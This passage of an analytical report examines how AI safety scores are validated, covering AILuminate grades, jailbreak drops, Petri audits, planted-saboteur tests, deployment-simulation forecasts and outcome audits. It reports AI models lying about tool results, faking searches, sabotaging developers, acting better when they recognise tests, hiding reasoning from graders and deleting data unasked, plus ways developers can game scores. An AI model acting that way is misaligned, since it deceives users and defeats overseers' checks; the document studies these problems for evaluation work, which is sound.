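Each of the two Mistral models earned a Fair by itself and a Good with a filter that screened its output, which shows why a grade belongs to a system and not to a model's weights. Under MLCommons's rules, a vendor that adds even a new system prompt (standing instructions to the model) after the test must present the product as untested.

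A relative grade doesn't show how often a system fails. A newer MLCommons test of jailbreak resistance sets the boundaries between grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference system with a violation rate of about 15.4%. "Good" on that scale includes systems that give a violating response to nearly one test prompt in four. Relative grades also depend on the reference system. If small open models improve, the reference rate falls, and a product whose behavior hasn't changed may drop from Good to Fair.

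Grader error also affects the grades. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the grader to miss as few violations as possible, which led to many false alarms. They argue that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the reference system's score contains the same false alarms, but adding equal false alarms to both systems' rates moves the ratio between them closer to 1. Suppose 1% of the reference system's responses and 4% of another system's are violations, and the grader catches every violation but also flags 3% of acceptable responses. The measured rates are about 4.0% and 6.9%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.7 and the weaker system's grade rises from Poor to Fair. False alarms thus push every system towards Good. With this grader, even a system that never gave a violating response would have a measured rate of 3%, which is too high for Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that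 a result's margin of error can span several grades.

The grading rules limit what the score means. A response with medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the grader does not check whether the advice is true, so a chatbot could recommend a fatal dose with a disclaimer and pass. A chatbot that refused every request would have no violations. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. They also report the precautions they did not take, including comparing the test prompts with prompts from a system in use.

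The simulated users are also easier to resist than a determined attacker. In a preliminary study reported by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* takes a step towards measuring this by adding known jailbreak techniques to the prompts. Of 39 unnamed systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack, and six of those fell by two grades. The test was still a draft in June 2026, and MLCommons warns that its grader's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

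### Petri and its improvised conversations

AILuminate's prompts are fixed in advance, but Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which one model improvises a conversation to see how another behaves. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore, and an auditor model turns it into a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. The auditor can send messages, rewrite the other model's system prompt, invent tools for it to use, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

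The first release of Petri had 111 seed instructions. Anthropic ran them on 14 models and observed deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make the conversations harder to recognise as tests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. The handover partly answers the objection that Anthropic was using its own tool to grade its own and its competitors' models.

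Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an adaptive auditor can follow up on an evasive answer, but this also means that no two models get quite the same test. Like other red-teaming, Petri can't estimate how often a model will misbehave in use, and at best it ranks models correctly.

One way to check an audit of this kind is to plant failures and see whether it finds them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audits this way. They trained three models to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging but thin evidence. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and a saboteur that conceals its behaviour would be harder to catch. Because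 a person worked with the agent, the result is also weak evidence about scores that a machine produces alone.

### Two rankings that agree

Another check is to compare Petri with a very different test. Sheahan and Carroll (June 2026) did this at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and had 15 models from four companies write the next response. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each response contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, without a list of what to count. A model's score was the share of its responses in which the judge found a problem.

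For comparison, they used a chart of Petri scores that the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike published in January, and inferred the names of unlabelled models from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model's position differed by two places between the rankings, two models' positions differed by one place, and the other eight matched exactly.

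Such close agreement is surprising because the chats are mundane, while Petri's scenarios are long and invented and test for deception and resistance to oversight. About two thirds of the chats contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll give two explanations and say they are unsure which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad safety tendency that also shapes how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or common and mostly minor failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores. A model that makes up facts, complies too readily or refuses at the wrong moments will do so in Petri's scenarios as well as in chats about homework. In that case, the agreement would suggest that both tests measure everyday quality, and a good Petri score would be weaker evidence that a model won't resist oversight.

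The size of the chat sample gives some reason to prefer the more cautious explanation. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 10,000, so very rare failures can't have affected the chat ranking much. They could have influenced Petri's ranking only if models that commit them also commit more of the common ones, which is possible, but the comparison doesn't show it. Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and two rankings that follow release dates will agree whatever else they measure. Planted failures could help test this too. A model that sabotaged its developer but behaved normally in everyday conversation should do well on the chats, and a low Petri score would show that Petri's total responds to more than common failures.

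A further weakness is that the judge is an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge may favour other OpenAI models. When they replaced it with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is named after. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common safety tests really measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores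 on each safety test.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the two alignment tests looked much like additional capability tests. A company could improve its scores on these tests by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety.

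A high correlation with capability means that a safety test adds little to what a capability test already shows. It doesn't prove that the safety test is wrong, because more capable models may cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random numbers would have a low correlation with capability too.

The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are less uniform. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), from a company that sells AI testing, compared leading models on made-up facts, bias, harmful content and jailbreaks, and found that models that reasoned better were not necessarily safer. Sometimes a lack of ability improves the score. In a pilot test for AILuminate that combined images with text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood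 the request. A more capable version might understand it and comply. A buyer therefore can't assume that a safety score rises or falls with capability, and anyone who publishes one should report the correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

A 2025 review of validity by Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures come with no guidance on what value should lead someone to change a system or decide against using it. For each type of harm, the measures covered only a narrow set of the conditions that could lead to it. AILuminate does set thresholds, but it bases them on what small open models achieve, not on how much harm anyone considers acceptable. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for identifying which abilities each question in a benchmark measures. It could reveal that a safety test mostly rewards reading comprehension, but it could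 not show that systems with better scores cause people less harm.

### Scores as targets

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer whose sales depend on a grade can raise it in several ways without making the product safer. It can train the model on leaked test prompts, teach it to refuse anything that resembles a test topic, or filter its output with a copy of the grader to block answers the grader would mark as violations. It can also submit a more cautious version than the one it sells.

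MLCommons has a defence against each of these. It hides the official prompts and the grader, holds reserve prompts that it can swap in to check for overfitting, discourages tuning a model to refuse the listed topics, and can permanently ban a developer that breaks its rules. Governments have similar worries. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on a chemistry test that Scale AI built with a US government centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company keeps the test data out of circulation. Secrecy has a practical limit, because an outsider testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the prompts to those servers, a risk that MLCommons itself lists.

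Optimising for a score no longer takes much human effort. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public tests for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Such training may well make a model safer, but a higher score on the same test is then weak evidence of improved safety, so developers need results from tests that were not used in the training.

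A model can also distort its score by recognising a test and behaving better than usual. If a model fails in 5% of real situations but recognises 80% of test prompts and answers all of those acceptably, its measured failure rate will be 1%. A model that fails in 2% of real situations and never recognises a test will look worse, with a measured rate of 2%. The next section covers how often models recognise tests. Prompts from real chats, such as those in WildChat, are less likely to reveal that the model is being tested, which is one of the main reasons to use them.

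### Risk that builds up over several steps

AILuminate scores one response at a time, and MLCommons is still developing a standard for agents. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when assessors apply the same approach to agents. In its main example, an agent preparing a marketing email for an online shop reads internal pricing information, writes a draft that includes some of it, and copies the draft to an outside marketing platform. Reading prices, drafting emails and copying drafts to the platform are all part of the agent's job, but this sequence breaks company policy because it sends confidential prices outside the company.

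Cong and colleagues built 100 such cases. They paired each with a harmless case that ends in the same action, for example one in which the draft contains only public prices. Other pairs differ in whether someone gave a required approval or where a document is going. The first checker received only the full final action and the company's policies, and it caught 9% of the violations. The second also received the earlier steps and the relevant records, which it used to work out what the draft contained, where it was going and who had approved it. It caught 96%. Across five language models, the first checker caught between 7% and 13% of the violations and the second between 88% and 97%.

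The 9% is low by design because Cong and colleagues excluded any case in which a single action revealed the violation, so it doesn't estimate how much a step-by-step check would miss in an ordinary company. The result still shows that adding more checks of the same kind won't reveal a risk that lies in the combination of steps. A score that averages those checks would be close to perfect despite that risk.

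A safeguard needs more than the history of earlier steps to catch these violations reliably. One set of rules that could read all the earlier steps, but did not work out the state of the task, still let 92% of them through. GuardAgent, which reasons about the whole sequence, let through 39%. Both safeguards looked much better when measured in the more usual way, by the share of tasks whose outcome broke a policy, at 12% and 3% respectively.

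Cong and colleagues then examined four weeks of logs from a marketing agent in use at an online retailer. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of outcomes violated policy, but the researchers measured its residual risk at 0.61. The 8% includes only violations that had already produced a bad outcome. Residual risk also includes actions that would break policy given everything the agent had done so far, such as sending a pending draft that contained restricted information. The researchers confirmed these by replaying the actions in a sealed environment. They define residual risk as a share of risky tasks, not of all tasks, so 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of the agent's work was unsafe.

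The checker that works out the state of the task costs about $0.0028 per action and typically adds less than half a second, so a company could check a million actions for about $2,800. Reviewing the alarms would cost far more. The checker wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless twins in the main experiment. At that rate, a million mostly harmless actions would produce nearly 60,000 false alarms.

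## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

The most direct way to validate a system-level indicator is to predict a failure rate, release the system, and measure the rate again in the same way. OpenAI has done this for several GPT-5 models with a method it calls *deployment simulation*, in which an unreleased model replies to messages from recent real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the rates OpenAI later measured.

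### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
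4. The developer settles the list of failure categories and fixes an automated grader for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users, and the developer compares the two rates.

Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over a longer exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

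Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used GPT-5 only as a source of conversations to replay, and made forecasts for the other three releases. For each release, they tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI prohibits or restricts, such as hate, and most of the other nine concern dishonest conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

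The table shows three of the more accurate forecasts for GPT-5.4, followed by three of the less accurate ones.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
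| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best on the behavior in the first row, lying about tools, which more than tripled between the two models. The replay showed nearly all of the increase in advance.

### Direction and size of the changes

Developers deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which failures will become more common. OpenAI usually relies on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In the categories of prohibited content that these prompts cover, which are only some of the total, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases where the real failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories,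 the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time.

The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in any of the models and so couldn't indicate a direction of change. This shows a weakness of using a small set of prompts, but it also means much of the gap between the methods comes from one category. When cases with smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16.

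The forecasts also track the size of the rates. Across all 60 category-release pairs, the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

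These figures are less impressive than they look because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so the old rates alone predict most of the pattern. From the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused unchanged. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

### The assumption that nothing changes

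Williams and colleagues registered this comparison in advance as their main test, and the simulation failed it. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a lower error than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was slightly higher (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence for the simulation).

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the sample contains $N$ replies and the grader flags $K$ of them, a forecast rate $p$ receives the penalty

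$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

This rule rewards honest forecasts, but the overall result depends mainly on a few frequent kinds of dishonesty and gives little information about the rarer and more serious categories. For extremism, the gap between the two methods' penalties was about one-seventieth of the gap for fabricated facts.

The paper defends the method by arguing that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It had a lower error than the no-change assumption in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and selecting those categories afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is off by at least 1.5-fold in every one. A developer needs to know whether the rate will really change when the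 forecast differs a lot from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall, but the rate rose.

Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one is more reliable, because errors that affect both largely cancel. The 92% figure comes from such comparisons. They are useful for deciding whether a new model is better or worse than the last, but they don't estimate how many people will encounter a failure.

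The forecasts' errors were also lopsided. Five of the 20 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

There is a complication about when OpenAI made these forecasts. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before release. In April, after release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, still without having seen the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods and corrected them. Williams and colleagues give the results for each version:

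| Version of the analysis | Lower error than assuming no change | Lower error than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they were not significantly better than either alternative. The April revision was blind, so the team wasn't fitting its forecasts to the answers. Williams and colleagues say the last result should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

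### Why some forecasts missed

The largest miss was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders later found 35.2, which is 21 times as many.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies comes from the replay environment. The original forecast used the same model and environment as that replay, so any difference between the two comes from the change in conversations.

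The replay environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. That makes the 21-fold error less worrying for future forecasts. However, the two kinds of error can offset each other, so removing one can expose the other.

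Traffic mattered less here, but these were successive versions of one product, released only months apart. A release that gave people new tools could change what they ask far more. Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. The typical week-to-week variation within one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions make that comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

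Failure rates are harder to forecast for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks, it gave this second model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% is the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to a model, but not that the resulting forecasts are accurate.

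### What a matching rate leaves open

Even a perfect match would apply only to the traffic OpenAI sampled. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, employees, coding agents and everyone who uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). It also left out conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital that builds a product on the API can't assume the rates apply to its patients.

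The same automated grader, a version of GPT-5, labelled the replies before and after release. If it misses half of all failures, the forecast and the later measurement could both be 10 per 100,000 while the true rate is 20 both times. Agreement between them shows that the grader's flags are predictable, but checking whether the flags are right would require human labels on a sample of each model's replies.

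For categories of dishonest conduct, the grader also reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that reveals less there may receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

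The audit in step 3 is meant to find unknown failures, which counting known ones can't reveal. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of the replayed replies would have exposed it before release. For GPT-5.4 they found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit detects anything that happens at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected one fairly common behaviour in hindsight.

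### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests, whether they measured ability or misbehaviour. Obvious clues made these easy to recognise, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution".

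A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests for misbehaviour. It explicitly mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those tests. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

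This is the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests, though the check was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

The problem with conventional tests has persisted. The evaluation group Apollo Research, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, said that GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

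### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat messages, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the rate in each category with the rate in real use.

The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but less helpful for choosing between two models. In a similar test on three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would perform better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for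 estimates based on recent private conversations.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in their forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

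Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold across the eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. The two calculations must differ, perhaps because a few rates close to zero produced enormous ratios. But a separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors for the six. Old chatbot conversations contain little of the work that people now give to agents, so they are a poor basis for forecasting what goes wrong in that work.

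Sheahan and Carroll could measure all these errors only because they work at OpenAI and had the real rates. An auditor who uses WildChat to assess another company's model doesn't have those rates to check against, and doesn't know whether conversations with old versions of ChatGPT predict that model's failures equally well.

### Forecasts published with later models

OpenAI has since published such forecasts in its system cards, where readers can hold the company to them. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards acted. It described the method as experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family.

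Most of this apparent 85% fall probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same updated method, it found no significant difference. The method's value depends on checking forecasts after release, but OpenAI acknowledged that the changes had made it infeasible to validate its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. These were the first forecasts in the series after the GPT-5.4 study. OpenAI said it would make validation a priority for future cards.

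OpenAI did report how closely a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations matched that model's real replies. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison tests the replay environment but not the effect of changed traffic. The card also lists four changes between the models as statistically significant, including a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI used a lenient threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, about two changes would appear significant by chance.

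One forecast did get a rough check. Replays of employees' coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's traffic.

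In September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra's chain of thought reveals less. In all these cases, OpenAI made the forecasts, chose the graders and held the data. To replicate the work independently, researchers would need access to a developer's logs, or another developer would need to publish its own forecasts and outcomes.

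### A rule for judging forecasts

Bank regulators have long had to decide when a bank's risk forecasts are too inaccurate to trust. Each day, a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators then count how often its losses exceeded that estimate, a procedure known as *backtesting*. Over 250 trading days, accurate estimates produce 2.5 breaches on average. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, divides the counts into three zones. Up to four breaches are acceptable, five to nine raise doubts and can oblige the bank to hold more capital, and ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the model is faulty.

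The zones allow for luck, since an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year but only about 1 chance in 4,000 of ten or more. The test can miss a bad model. If losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as the bank claims, the count still has a 44% chance of falling in the acceptable zone.

The same rule can apply to any forecast of a failure rate. The developer multiplies the forecast rate by the number of uses it will check, and states beforehand what count would discredit the forecast and what would then follow. In 700,000 conversations, the forecast for calculator hacking implied about 12 cases and the measured rate implies about 246, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. However, with samples this large, even tolerable forecasts fail a statistical test. The harassment forecast implied about 256 cases and the measured rate implies 444.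 That gap is also far beyond chance, but a 1.7-fold error may not change any decision. An AI version of the rule would therefore need a stated tolerance, such as a factor of two. The developer would also need to keep the old graders and software running until the results are in, so that changes like those after GPT-5.5 don't make the forecast impossible to check.

Very rare harms are hard both to forecast and to check. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a developer forecasts one failure in 10 million conversations, and the true rate is ten times higher. A check of a million conversations would still have a 37% chance of finding no failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this. Extrapolating from near-failures can also help estimate somewhat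 rarer failures. Both methods still depend on the sampled conversations resembling those that will cause the harm.

Backtesting is almost useless for checking forecasts of rare catastrophes. If a developer claims that its system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and is right, there is a 99% chance of ten years without one. That chance is still 90% if the true annual risk is 1 in 100, so a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the developer's claim over a risk ten times higher. At the higher risk, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe, and no AI system will stay unchanged for that long.

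## Outcome studies of systems that decide about people

When a system helps decide who gets medical care, a job or a benefit, researchers can collect many people's records and compare what happened to them. These studies can reveal a fault that developers miss when they check predictions against results, because a system can accurately predict the wrong thing.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

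Many US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to help choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used scoring algorithm. It compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the cost of each patient's care and how ill the patient was. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

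At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and by one test its scores were fair, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The gap arose because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of costs understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

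A reviewer who checked one patient's score would probably have found nothing wrong. The insurance data could be correct and the next year's bills close to the forecast. The fault appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score, using a measure of health the algorithm wasn't trained to predict.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted nearly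 doubled the share, a smaller increase than in the simulation.

Doctors who reviewed patients individually did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at random among those with similar scores. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

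The main study covered only one hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new score reduced that gap by 84%.

### The impact ratio

In hiring, auditors often don't know who would have done the job well, so they compare how often a system selects people from different groups. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

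Under the US *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators also look for a statistically significant difference. The gap in the example narrowly meets that standard, with a test statistic of 2.1 against a required 1.96. If each group had 20 applicants, and 12 passed in one and 9 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the statistic would fall to 0.95 and chance could easily explain the gap.

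The ratio also depends on whether auditors count acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but applicants from the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses this ratio. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must publish a summary giving impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a poor result does not by itself require an employer to stop using the tool.

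The published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them. Researchers cited by Bommasani and colleagues call the result "null compliance". If an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Employers with poor ratios also have the most reason to decide they are exempt, so the published ratios may be better than average.

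In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that applicants often don't know when an AI tool has screened them. These applicants are unlikely to complain, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss many violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law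 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

### When every system rejects the same person

An audit of one tool can't show what happens to a person who encounters several. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if the rejected pairs don't overlap, every candidate still has at least two companies willing to hire them. Researchers call the first pattern *outcome homogeneity*, and Toups and colleagues call it a *systemic failure* when every available system fails the same person.

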